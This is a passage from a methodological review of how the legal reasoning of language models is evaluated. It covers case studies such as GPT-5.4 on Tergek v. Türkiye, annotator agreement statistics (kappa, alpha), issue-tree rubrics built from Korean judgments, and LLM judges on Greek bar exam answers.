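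The Strasbourg judges held by four votes to three that withholding his wife's printouts did not violate Article 10. The majority accepted that the refusal had a basis in Turkish law because the parties had not disputed it. On necessity, the majority relied on the Turkish Constitutional Court's earlier judgment in *Diyadin Akdemir*. According to that judgment, inspecting photocopies under the rules for books and periodicals would place an unreasonable burden on prisons and courts. The majority added that nobody checks printouts before publication, that they could contain hidden messages, and that prisoners had other ways to get reading material.

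GPT-5.4 predicted a violation with all three prompts. Raina and colleagues criticise its explanations from the plain and expert prompts in detail. With the expert prompt, the model wrote that the circumstances strongly supported a finding of unlawfulness, but moved on to the next step without making that finding. Raina and colleagues object that the Court is always firm on this point. Both explanations scored only 2 for necessity. The researchers suggest that the model lacked the judges' tacit understanding that a prison needs a workable system of security checks.

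Much the same criticism applies to the three dissenting judges. They had "serious doubts" about lawfulness but did not resolve the question, arguing instead that even if the ban was lawful, Türkiye had not shown it to be necessary. GPT-5.4's explanation with the guide prompt has the same structure. Both the explanation and the dissent include the objection that the prison had ignored the content of the pages. The dissenters also noted that the ban had no exceptions for material on health or education.

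GPT-5.4's explanations have two faults, regardless of which judges were right. First, GPT-5.4 never dealt with the main argument for the ban, the burden on prisons, although the facts it received included that argument in a summary of *Diyadin Akdemir*. In all three explanations, it dismisses the Constitutional Court's ruling on Tergek as a formulaic reference to earlier case law without discussing what that case law said. The dissenters did discuss the case law and explained why they found it inadequate.

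The other fault is that GPT-5.4 misused a precedent. With the guide prompt, it wrote that blanket restrictions without an analysis of content are generally incompatible with the proportionality test. It cited three application numbers in support, including that of *Animal Defenders International*, a British case from 2013. In *Tergek*, the European Court of Human Rights cites that decision for nearly the opposite point, that a general rule can be more practical than examining each case separately. GPT-5.4 had only the decision's number and had to rely on memory for its content.

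The researchers correctly write that the model relied too heavily on the judge's finding of unlawfulness, but they are mistaken that the Constitutional Court overturned it. That finding concerned the sister's printouts, and it stood. The Constitutional Court dismissed Tergek's complaint about the late delivery of those pages and the loss of his wife's. The finding deserved less weight because the Strasbourg Court had declared the complaint about the sister's printouts inadmissible, as the Turkish judge had already put the matter right.

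Across all the cases, Raina and colleagues found five recurring errors. They consider three the most serious: vague conclusions where the Court is firm, too much reliance on the findings of national courts, and shallow analysis of proportionality. The other two are the bias towards violations and a tendency to cite too many facts. GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs of the facts per case, while the Court cited about 13. The model's main difficulty was weighing the facts. It found 81% to 86% of the paragraphs that the Court relied on and that it had been able to see, and it never cited a paragraph that didn't exist.

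### A divided court as the standard

The judges in *Tergek* had information that the model lacked. In its assessment, the Court refers to ten paragraphs from elsewhere in the judgment, and six of these set out the Turkish government's arguments, which GPT-5.4 did not receive. The model's input also did not show that the parties agreed on lawfulness. Raina and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible reason why the model's finding differed from the Court's.

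With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the Court on lawfulness and named the same two provisions of Turkish law. That step still got a low score because the analysis was very short and did not separate lawfulness from legitimate aim. The Court itself dealt with lawfulness in two sentences.

In other ways the model had more help than a lawyer with a pending case would have. It had a list of the precedents the judges later cited and a statement of facts they wrote after hearing both sides. The statement in *Tergek* includes the remark that the prison's decision on the wife's pages "did not in any way address the content". All three explanations rely on this remark, which a reader could easily take as a sign that the prisoner would win.

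Lawyers also disagreed about the judgment. Völkerrechtsblog's *Blanket Bans behind Bars* (2025) calls it "a troubling departure" from the Court's earlier decisions, and Verfassungsblog's *Behind Bars, Beyond Rights* (2025) also criticises the majority's caution. The European Court of Human Rights' *Referral of Tergek v. Türkiye to the Grand Chamber* (2025) reports that a panel of judges sent the case to the Court's highest formation on 15 September 2025. The judgment used as the standard for GPT-5.4's reasoning therefore never became final.

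If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, all three of GPT-5.4's predictions would have been right, but its explanations would have been no better or worse. Raina and colleagues recognise that a wrong prediction can result from real ambiguity in a case, which is one reason they care more about reasoning than accuracy. But they judge the reasoning against the majority's assessment, so the ambiguity affects the ratings too. The same explanations would probably have scored higher on necessity if measured against the dissent. In split decisions, raters could use both opinions and check whether the model had dealt with the best argument on each side, a test GPT-5.4 would still have failed in *Tergek*.

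### Accuracy and expert reasoning in other fields

*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same relation in seven tasks from cosmology, psychology and medicine. One task is to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In the paper's example, two models correctly predict a high risk for the same patient. One cites the patient's fever and fast heartbeat, as a doctor might. The other cites his age, which is only 37, and his visible distress, neither of which doctors would prioritize.

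For each task, experts revised and approved a list of criteria that people in the field use. A language model splits an explanation into *n* separate claims and compares them with the criteria. Each claim gets a score *a* of 1 for a complete match, 0.5 for a partial match or 0 for none. A claim that matches several criteria keeps its best score, and one without a basis in the data gets 0. The explanation's score is the average,

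*T* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)/*n*.

Havaldar and colleagues tested six models from 2025 with four prompting methods on 100 examples per task. Most correlations between explanation scores and accuracy were weak or not statistically significant. When the models predicted cardiac arrest with the simplest prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest explanation score (0.675) but was right only 45% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 68% of the time, with an explanation score of 0.529. The two measures agreed in some cases, as both Gemini models came last on both.

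The researchers calculate that a sample of 100 has an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, but only a 17% chance if the true correlation is 0.10. Their results are evidence against a moderate correlation in most of the tasks but don't rule out a weak one. By the same formula, the human rights study had a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 if its 60 outputs were independent, and a 27% chance if each case counts as one observation.

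The score also makes a strong correlation less likely, because a claim only has to help explain the model's own prediction. A model that predicts no sepsis can score well by citing normal vital signs, even if the patient develops sepsis a few hours later. With the simplest prompt, the models answered the yes-or-no question about cardiac arrest correctly between 38.5% and 67.7% of the time, so many of their correct answers could have been luck. That would weaken any correlation with explanation quality.

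A 2024 medical study by Jin and colleagues found flawed rationales behind correct answers by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images. Such flaws can occur even when good reasoning and right answers are closely related. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, where students did the marking, flawless explanations and right answers had a correlation of 0.76, calculated from the published counts. The correlation is this high partly because a wrong conclusion itself counted as a flaw. Even so, 15 of the 49 right answers had a flawed explanation.

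## How annotators are instructed and how far they agree

Annotators' training, their instructions and the information they are given can all affect how many explanations they mark as flawed. If two annotators with the same instructions often disagree, a third could get a noticeably different result from the same explanations.

### Who annotates and what it costs

Chlapanis and colleagues had a law professor and a law student as annotators. Raina and colleagues and Le used law students, and Mishra and colleagues used students whose field they don't report. For *COURTREASONER*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025) hired lawyers and paralegals through the freelancing site Upwork to score texts written by AI research tools. The tools were given the facts of an American appeal and told to write the court's reasoning for one side. The annotators scored each text from 0 to 4 on three criteria: the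 relevance of the precedents it cited, whether it identified the conditions under which each precedent applies ("constraint extraction"), and the validity of its arguments.

A second annotator with the same training may not catch what the first one misses, because two people who share a misconception won't disagree about it. The students in the study by Mishra and colleagues cross-checked their work at the end to resolve discrepancies, but their published notes still call Castor's contract claim a tort.

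Expert time is the main limit on these studies. Han and colleagues needed 300 hours for 292 texts. The minimum rate was 40 to 50 an hour (presumably dollars), so the total was at least 12,000. Expert analysis of only ten cases in the main study by Namazov and colleagues cost thousands of euros. Getting a second opinion on one explanation takes time that could go to a new one. Reviewing the 120 explanations from Mishra and colleagues once, at 30 to 60 minutes each, takes 60 to 120 hours, which may be why they measured agreement on only ten.

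### What the annotators see

An annotator who can see the question may fill gaps in an explanation without noticing, as may have happened with the ski accident. Namazov and colleagues prevented this by hiding the rest of the case from the expert who judged the passages. They were testing two techniques that pick out the passages a program's prediction supposedly rests on. One legal expert, Expert A, read the facts of ten human rights cases and selected the passages that supported a violation. Expert A knew which article was at issue and that the Court had found a violation, but did not see the Court's reasoning. Expert B then judged the passages selected by Expert A and by both techniques.

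Ideally, Expert B would not have known which passages a person wrote, but the formatting may have revealed it. In the printed examples, the programs' passages are in lower case and often break off mid-sentence, while Expert A's are ordinary prose. This probably had little effect on the result, because many of the programs' passages were fragments that no reader could have found convincing.

Annotators can also see several explanations at once. The students who rated GPT-5.4's human rights analyses saw them in pairs, which makes differences easier to spot. But an average analysis may get a higher rating beside a poor one than beside a good one. Raina and colleagues balanced the pairings and randomised the order, so they rely more on the ranking of the prompts than on the scores.

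### Knowing that the answer is right

Annotators who know that an answer is right may read its explanation charitably and treat a false statement as a slip of wording. In the labels published by Mishra and colleagues, students found false or irrelevant premises behind 59 of 70 wrong conclusions but only 9 of 48 right ones. This pattern is consistent with charitable reading, but it would also appear if the students were impartial, because errors in the premises tend to produce wrong answers.

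The scores from Han and colleagues are similarly ambiguous. GPT-4o Deep Research averaged 3.08 for argument validity when it argued for the side that had won in court and 2.25 when it argued for the losing side. The losing side probably had weaker arguments, but annotators familiar with the court's opinion may also have been harder to persuade.

An experiment on school mathematics separates right answers from good reasons more cleanly. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning but kept the right answer. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, left a necessary fact out of the problem, or replaced the argument with a circular one. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution gives a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" as the reason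 he must have 20 trucks.

The researchers had 195 American adults grade such solutions. The participants recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers as flawed, and 80.3% of those with wrong answers. The difference of 5.8 percentage points has a margin of error of about 5 points, assuming the 585 judgements of each type are independent. The difference may also be due to the kinds of flaws, which were not the same in the two groups. Participants did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step, and the solutions with wrong answers were not made by removing steps.

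These participants had no answer key, so they knew an answer was right only if they had worked it out. Legal annotators usually have the key, and their material is much harder than the question about Jeff's trucks. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a right answer can keep a human grader from noticing bad reasoning, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in law.

Language models were often worse at this than people. GPT-6 Astra gave the circular solution full marks and credited the student with an equation the student never wrote. A human annotator could be too generous in the same way.

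Researchers have tried several precautions against biased annotation. *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles* (2024) told annotators to judge the premises and the conclusion independently. Mishra and colleagues had their students mark all the premises before the conclusion, though the students could consult the expert answer throughout. *From Dissonance to Insights* did not tell its two human rights experts how the Court had decided. The experts predicted the outcome themselves and marked the passages that supported their prediction. The researchers worried that experts who were given an outcome they disagreed with would justify it in a biased way.

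A direct test would give two groups of annotators the same legal explanation and tell only one group whether the answer is right. For Marla's domicile question, the other group would see the premises but not the chosen option or Glannon's conclusion. The test would work only on some explanations, because many reveal their answer before the last step.

### Defining the labels

Namazov and colleagues found little guidance on how to judge legal passages, so four legal experts wrote their own guidelines. The experts labelled three pilot decisions independently, met to discuss their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They repeated this with four, then two, then three more decisions, twelve in all. In a later training round, each expert spent about an hour per decision. At that pace, the pilots would have taken the four experts about 48 hours combined.

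The guidelines set two thresholds. Passages *support* a violation if together they count in favour of it, even if important information is missing. They are *sufficient* if they contain more or less everything an expert needs to infer a violation. The guidelines also settle smaller questions to prevent disputes. For instance, annotators may look outside a passage to identify whom a pronoun refers to, but may not supply context that the program left out. The team had planned to label every passage separately, but dropped this after the training round because single passages gave so little information about the outcome.

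Mishra and colleagues gave their students an 11-step guide to applying the error types. In it, they told the students to study a worked example first and double-check each label, and encouraged them to try the legal question themselves.

An agreement figure that covers both premises and conclusions can count one disagreement twice, because the conclusion's label depends on the premises. Suppose one student marks the remark about Marla's "somewhat ambiguous" intent as a misinterpretation and another accepts it. The first must then label the conclusion "right conclusion from false premises", while the second labels it free of error.

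An annotation guide also has to say what to do after the first mistake. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), annotators stopped at the first wrong step, so they never had to decide whether a valid deduction from a mistaken premise is itself a mistake. But they also didn't record later errors. If a legal explanation began with a harmless slip, such as calling Pollux a company, this rule would leave a serious mistake after it unrecorded.

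Even detailed definitions leave room for judgement. In the scoring guide from Han and colleagues, a text gets 3 points for validity if most of its arguments are valid but have minor gaps, and 2 points if several are invalid. Two lawyers who read a text's arguments the same way can still differ on whether a gap is minor.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. This *raw agreement* can be high by chance, especially if one label is very common. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

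κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the raw agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose that two experts judge 16 explanations and agree on 14, so that *P*ₒ = 0.875. In one case, each expert calls eight explanations aligned and eight not aligned. Chance agreement is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and

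κ = (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

In another case, each expert calls 15 explanations aligned and rejects one, but they reject different ones. They again agree on 14 of 16. Chance agreement is now (15/16)² + (1/16)² = 0.883, and

κ = (0.875 − 0.883) / (1 − 0.883) = −0.07.

The negative kappa means that the study contains no evidence that the experts can agree on which explanations to reject. It does not mean that they were wrong about the 14 explanations they both accepted. The value is also extremely sensitive to individual judgments, since kappa would have been 1 if both experts had rejected the same explanation.

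*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from all items. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also treat a 4 and a 5 as closer together than a 1 and a 5. For the two cases above, alpha is 0.76 and −0.03, slightly higher than kappa because it corrects for small samples.

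Researchers can make labels less skewed when they choose what to annotate. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* uses 255 solutions with wrong answers and 45 with right ones for each task, so that correct steps would not far outnumber the incorrect ones. A study of bad reasons behind right answers would instead need mostly right answers, with enough flawed explanations among them.

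### Why 97% agreement can give a kappa of 0.14

Raina and colleagues had three students record whether each of the four legal steps appeared in GPT-5.4's analyses. Raw agreement was 97%, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.14. For comprehensiveness, 87% of the ratings were within one point of each other and alpha was 0.09. For conciseness, the figures were 91% and 0.11. The researchers call the low kappa and alpha values an artefact. Nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale, so chance alone would produce high agreement.

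One can check this explanation for the steps, because the published averages imply the underlying counts. The students gave 720 labels, three for each of 240 steps, and only 13 of these labels were "absent". They disagreed on 11 steps. The 13 labels must therefore be spread over those 11 steps, with one student calling the step absent in nine cases and two students in the other two. No step was absent according to all three. These counts reproduce the published kappa:

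κ = 1 − (22/720) / (2 × 13/720 × 707/720) = 0.14

The numerator is the observed share of disagreeing pairs, since each disputed step produces two, and the denominator is the share expected by chance.

Kappa is low because the students rarely agreed on which steps were missing. When one student called a step absent, each of the others agreed only 15% of the time. The skew in the labels makes raw agreement uninformative, since random labels with these frequencies would agree 96.5% of the time, but it doesn't force kappa to be low. If all three students had called the same four steps absent and one had added a fifth, there would still be 13 "absent" labels, but kappa would be 0.92.

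Namazov and colleagues' training round is a real example of better agreement on skewed labels. In their final labels, the experts marked only 8% of one technique's passages and 5% of the other's as supporting the outcome, yet alpha was 0.73 and 0.53.

For comprehensiveness, the raw figure overstates agreement because the ratings are bunched. Suppose that 45% of the ratings are 5, 38% are 4, 12% are 3, 3% are 2 and 2% are 0. This invented distribution has about the same mean and spread as the students' ratings. Two ratings drawn from it at random would be within one point of each other 80% of the time, so the observed 87% is only modestly better than chance.

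An alpha of 0.09 means that the students' ratings of the same step differed 91% as much as two randomly chosen ratings would be expected to. GPT-5.4's analyses may have been so similar in quality that there were few differences for the students to agree on. That would support the researchers' explanation, but it would also mean that the individual scores mostly reflect differences between the students rather than between the analyses.

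Averaging helps somewhat. If a single rating has reliability α, the average of *k* annotators has a reliability of about

*k*α / (1 + (*k* − 1)α).

With α = 0.09, the average of three students' ratings has a reliability of 0.23, so the 0.25 used earlier to illustrate attenuation was realistic. It would take about 24 students to reach 0.7.

The ranking of the prompts is more reliable. All three students ranked the expert prompt first, the guide prompt second and the plain prompt last. Three people ranking at random would all agree only about once in 36 times. Each student's average for a prompt also covers 80 steps, so many individual errors cancel out. The ratings are therefore useful for comparing prompts but are weak evidence about any single analysis. Measuring the correlation between reasoning and correct predictions requires reliable ratings of single analyses.

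### Comparing agreement across studies

| Study | What the annotators judged | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Errors in ten explanations | – | κ = 0.82 |
| Le | Nine types of error in 480 outputs | – | κ = 0.72 |
| Namazov and colleagues, training round | Whether a passage supports the outcome | – | α = 0.73 and 0.53 |
| *From Dissonance to Insights* | Which words support the outcome | – | κ = 0.24 |
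| Raina and colleagues | Presence of a step | 97% | κ = 0.14 |
| Raina and colleagues | Comprehensiveness | 87% within one point | α = 0.09 |
| Han and colleagues | Citation relevance | 73–92% | – |
| Han and colleagues | Constraint extraction | 73–92% | – |
| Han and colleagues | Argument validity | 67–89% | – |

The highest agreement was measured under the easiest conditions. Three of the students working for Mishra and colleagues separately marked ten explanations by Mistral-7B, the weakest model in that study. The kappas for the three pairs of students were 0.86, 0.81 and 0.78. The researchers analysed Mistral first because they expected it to make many different errors. About 30% of its premises contained an error, so the labels were fairly balanced, and a small model's mistakes are probably easier to recognise than those of GPT-4-turbo.

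If the annotators only had to decide whether each premise contained an error, a kappa of 0.82 with that mix of labels would correspond to about 92% raw agreement. If just 5% of the premises contained errors, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.20. The figure of 0.82 therefore does not apply to stronger models, which make fewer errors, even if the annotators are just as careful.

In the Vietnamese study, two students marked each output independently, and Le then compared their labels. The kappa was 0.72, which researchers usually call "substantial" agreement, but Le doesn't state what counted as one item. If each item was a yes-or-no decision about one error type in one output, there were 4,320 decisions, and the students disagreed on roughly 290 of them. That would be about one disagreement for every two of the 594 errors in the final count.

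Han and colleagues report only raw agreement between two annotators. It was lowest for argument validity in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and task. They attribute this to the judgement being interpretive, which is plausible because a lawyer can usually look up what a precedent requires but has to weigh whether an argument meets the requirement. In their table, agreement on constraint extraction is higher than on citation relevance in only two of the 15 combinations and lower in seven, although they write that it was generally the highest. Some of the percentages are also hard to explain. One system had ten outputs per task, so its 88% agreement on constraint extraction is impossible if each output counts once.

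The score distributions allow a rough estimate of kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, assuming that both annotators had the same score distribution and that "agreement" means identical scores. For GPT-4o Deep Research on its standard task, kappa would be about 0.69 for citation relevance, 0.57 for constraint extraction and 0.51 for argument validity. Raw agreement was almost the same for citation relevance (84%) and constraint extraction (82%), but three quarters of the texts got 3 points for constraint extraction, so more of that agreement could be due to chance.

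High agreement between annotators also doesn't show that they are accurate. The two specialists in *From Dissonance to Insights* had a mean kappa of 0.24, far below that of the students who marked Mistral's errors, but this doesn't mean that the students knew more law. The specialists had to choose the relevant words in case descriptions that averaged 2,764 words. If the same fact appeared in two paragraphs and each specialist marked a different one, this counted as a disagreement even though they relied on the same reason.

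### Slips, vague instructions and legal disagreement

Annotators can disagree because one of them made a careless mistake, because the instructions were unclear, or because the law supports more than one view. A kappa of 0.24 could result from any of these.

*From Dissonance to Insights* examines why its two experts disagreed. The researchers expected few careless mistakes, because they had worked closely with both experts. The main cause the paper found was missing information about the legal context. The experts knew which articles the applicants had invoked, but not which complaint was the main one. For Article 6, the right to a fair trial, they also did not know which of its several parts was at issue. One expert might therefore look for signs of delay and the other for signs of bias, even though both were following the instructions.

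Other disagreements came from the law itself. The European Convention on Human Rights uses abstract terms so that judges can apply it to new situations, and lawyers can often justify the same outcome with different sources and arguments. Better instructions would not have removed this kind of disagreement, which also arose among the seven judges in *Tergek*, who all had the same case file.

Annotators' reasons for their labels on a disputed item can help show why they disagreed. A careless annotator will usually withdraw the label after rereading the passage. If the instructions were the problem, the annotators will agree on the law but not on what the label means. This may be what happened with the Thai examiners who gave one essay 1, 7 and 8 points, since they agreed that it lacked a citation. An exam board could decide in advance how many points to deduct for a missing citation, and a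 checklist of required elements does the same for other omissions. If both annotators understand the label and can defend their positions from legal sources, they probably disagree about the law itself.

Researchers should correct annotators' slips and keep a single label. If they change the instructions, they should relabel all the affected items, even those the annotators agreed on, because two people can agree on a label while reading a vague rule differently. With textbook questions, a single label is often reasonable even when lawyers would disagree about the real law, because Glannon's question fixes the rules. His analysis cannot settle a dispute about whether an argument he doesn't mention is also sound.

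Real legal disagreement between annotators is a finding, and forcing a consensus hides it. Le had the students resolve their differences in a group session moderated by the lead researcher. This produced a single set of labels, but readers can't tell which of the 594 errors were disputed. A majority vote would also hide disagreement. It would record nine of the 11 disputed steps in GPT-5.4's analyses as present and two as absent, without showing that annotators had disagreed about them.

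A study can report the spread between experts as a simple range. In the balanced example of 16 explanations, the experts both accepted seven and disagreed on two, so 7 to 9 explanations are aligned, or 44% to 56%, before any allowance for the small sample. In the skewed example, the range is 14 to 16. The two ranges are equally wide, although kappa is 0.75 in the balanced example and −0.07 in the skewed one.

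## Checklists from expert texts and language models as graders

Annotators disagree most on broad questions, such as how valid an argument is. A checklist replaces the broad question with several narrow ones, which researchers take from an expert text such as a court judgment or a sample exam answer. Narrow questions also suit an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's output for much less than a lawyer would charge.

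### From two measures to a list of steps

In an early version of the idea, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) graded explanations on two criteria in *LegalBench*, the collection of 162 tasks behind the Vals AI leaderboard. An explanation passed on *correctness* if it contained no error, and on *analysis* if it contained the inferences that lead from the facts to the conclusion. They used both criteria because some explanations were correct but only restated the rule.

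In one of their examples, BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas, has a factory in Florida, and has its headquarters in California, where its chief executive and board work. Its principal place of business is California, because the Supreme Court held in *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* that the phrase means the place where senior officers direct the company. A model might write, "The principal place of business is where the senior officers direct the company, so it is California." This explanation contains no false statement, but it omits the fact that BusinessMart's officers work in California.

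The automatic marker that Mishra and colleagues built would pass this sentence, because it checks only for errors in what the model wrote. A grader who scores analysis would fail it, but has to decide alone which inferences are necessary. A checklist gives the grader those inferences in advance. For instance, the four steps of the ski argument become four items, and the Llama-2 explanation that two experts accepted would miss the third, Rhode Island's own rule.

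### Issue trees from Korean judgments

Glannon's analyses are short enough to turn into checklists by hand. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) automatically turned 24,406 Korean district court judgments into checklists and called the result LEGIT. They used civil and administrative cases in which the law fixes the outcome. To avoid cases that depend on a judge's discretion, they excluded every judgment that mentions compensation for damages or for pain and suffering.

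Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned each judgment into a tree. The root contains what the plaintiff asks for and the court's final order. Every other node contains one party's argument and the court's conclusion on it, and each node branches into the narrower issues it depends on. In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer after a man's death, and the court dismissed the claim. They could win only if the death was an insured accident, which the policy defined as sudden, fortuitous and external. Whether it was external depended on whether the man choked or died of an existing condition.

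Gemini then corrected its own trees in a second pass, and the researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand. In a sample of 306 issues from the uncorrected training cases, they found few faults. The most common, at 5.2%, was an argument that had no basis in the stated facts and that the court had rejected for lack of evidence. A model that reads only the facts could hardly guess that a party would make such an argument. More generally, a judgment covers only the arguments the parties made, so a model gets no credit for a good argument that neither side raised.

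The model under test receives the facts and the claim, and must predict the court's order and give reasons. Lee and colleagues distinguish deduction errors from decomposition errors. In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 made a deduction error when it relied on a paramedic's report and wrongly concluded that the man had choked. The small Korean model EXAONE 3.5 made a decomposition error because it never listed the three conditions for an insured accident.

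### What the score rewards

An answer gets 5 points if it predicts the final order exactly, up to 2 for the issues it covers and up to 3 for the issues it decides as the court did. With *N* issues below the root, of which the answer covers *c* and decides *k* correctly, the score is

5 × (1 if the order is right, otherwise 0) + 2*c*/*N* + 3*k*/*N*.

The table applies this to three invented answers in a case with four issues.

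| Final order | Issues covered | Issues decided correctly | Points for issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 3 | 2 | 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 | 8 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Wrong | 4 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 |

The second answer reaches the right outcome with almost no reasoning, yet it scores higher than the third, which analyses every issue as the court did. An answer like the third is plausible, because an order counts as right only if details such as the amount and the date from which interest runs are also right. Anyone assessing the reasoning should therefore look at the points for issues and ignore the total.

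Those points do reveal some of the faults that don't show up in accuracy scores. A tree for Glannon's transfer question might have two issues: whether Connors could have sued in Illinois and whether convenience favours Illinois. The Llama-2 model chose the right answer but got the first issue wrong and never reached the second, so it would receive 1 of the 5 points for issues.

A grader can still miss a bad reason at the bottom of a tree. For most issues below the root, the grader only checks whether the model and the court agree that an argument succeeds or fails. A model can reach the court's conclusion for the wrong reason, as it can on a multiple-choice test. But it is less likely to get several issues right by luck than just one. If a model decided four independent issues by coin toss, it would get all four right only once in 16 attempts on average.

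The score also has no deductions, so a false statement about anything outside the tree does not lower it. Lee and colleagues left out citations because they had found at least 25 different Supreme Court case numbers attached to the same point of law, while each judgment cited only one or two. A checklist that required the court's own citation would have marked many good answers as wrong.

Of the 12 models that Lee and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier, GPT-4.1 did best, with an average of 5.71 out of 10. Answers with more points for issues were much more often right about the order, whereas the study of GPT-5.4's human rights analyses found a near-zero correlation. Lee and colleagues suggest that good reasoning causes good predictions, which is plausible because models usually got a higher issue wrong when they had got the narrower issues below it wrong. But the correlation could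 also arise because easy cases and stronger models raise both scores.

### How far lawyers and LLM judges agree on the issues

Two groups of Korean lawyers, seven people in all, independently checked answers to 44 cases with 300 issues. The work took 12.78 hours in total, or about 77 seconds for each decision on an issue. Agreement on total scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.87 for the lawyers, compared with 0.09 for the law students who rated GPT-5.4's analyses.

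Half of that total is for the outcome, which is comparatively easy to check, so the lawyers' agreement on the total could overstate their agreement on the reasoning. Suppose half the answers had the right order, the points for issues had a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two were unrelated. The variance of the total would then be 6.25 for the order plus 2.25 for the issues, or 8.5. An alpha of 0.87 means that disagreement accounts for 13% of that variance, or 1.1. If the lawyers agreed on every order, all of this disagreement would be about the issues, where it would make up 49% of the variance, and alpha for the issues alone would be only 0.51.

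Alpha for the total score could also understate how well the lawyers agreed on the issues. A single disagreement about an order puts two scores 5 points apart, and alpha uses squared differences. On the same assumptions, about four such disagreements in the 44 cases would produce all of the observed disagreement, even if the lawyers agreed perfectly on the issues. Alpha for the total therefore doesn't show how well they agreed on the reasoning.

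Lee and colleagues report no alpha for the issues alone, but they compare the labels for single issues (not covered, covered but wrong, covered and right) between the two groups of lawyers and between lawyers and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one of these comparisons, the macro F1 was 56%. That is well above chance for three labels, but it suggests much weaker agreement than the 0.87 does.

The GPT and Gemini models reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers when they graded the same answers. These figures also include the outcome points. Smaller open models agreed less with the lawyers, with an alpha of 0.53 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.20 for the 4B version.

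Gemini's mistakes were mostly on the lenient side. It often accepted a legal concept that was similar to the court's but different, and it rarely overlooked an issue that the lawyers had found. A grader like this might well pass the Llama-2 explanation that cited Rule 8(b)(6) but described a neighbouring rule. The automatic marker of Mishra and colleagues was too strict, and often flagged errors where there were none. The instructions may explain the difference, since a model tends to find what it is told to look for, whether that is an error or a match.

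Lee and colleagues also had the LLM judges read the full judgment and give each answer a single mark from 0 to 10. Every pair of judges agreed more closely when using the issue tree than when giving a single mark. The issue tree's outcome points can't fully explain this difference, because the single mark also rewarded a correct outcome. An answer that covered half the issues well earned 3 points if its outcome was wrong and 7 if it was right.

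### Marked passages in Greek bar exam answers

Building a tree for every question takes either a lot of labour or a lot of trust in a language model. Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) tried a less laborious method in *GreekBarBench*. Two Greek lawyers highlighted the published model answers to 310 bar exam questions, using one colour each for the facts, the cited articles and the analysis. Within each passage, they also marked the words an answer must not miss.

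In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with pure acetic acid from a mislabelled bottle. The assistant is liable for her own negligence under article 914 of the Civil Code, and the dermatologist is liable for his employee under article 922. An answer that names both people but only one article would lose marks for its citations. The lawyers set no fixed deduction for a missing element, so the grader must decide how much it matters when scoring each of the three aspects from 1 to 10.

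To test LLM judges, the two lawyers scored answers by five models to each of 87 questions, with an average alpha of 0.74. Chlapanis and colleagues then compared judges with lawyers by *soft pairwise accuracy*. For each pair of tested models, a statistical test gives a p-value for the hypothesis that one is better than the other, once from the lawyers' scores (*p*ₕ) and once from the judge's (*p*ₘ). The judge's accuracy is the average over all pairs of

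1 − |*p*ₕ − *p*ₘ|.

A judge scores well if it assigns high confidence to the same differences as the lawyers do. Even an uninformative judge can get a fairly high score. If the lawyers were certain about every pair and the judge always gave even odds (*p*ₘ = 0.5), it would still score 0.5.

| LLM judge | Without marked passages | With marked passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.723 | 0.856 |
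| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.542 | 0.372 |

The marked passages helped the stronger judges. Of the four weak judges, two improved very slightly, but Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano got worse, perhaps because they could not handle the longer instructions.

GPT-4.1-mini seems to match the two lawyers, who scored 0.85 against each other, but the comparison favours the model because its scores were measured against the lawyers' combined scores, which are less noisy than either lawyer's own. The comparison is also of rankings, and a judge that misgrades single answers at random can still rank the models correctly because its errors average out over 87 questions. The result supports using GPT-4.1-mini for a leaderboard, but provides little evidence about whether a lawyer could trust its verdict on one explanation.

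### Checklists against pairwise preference

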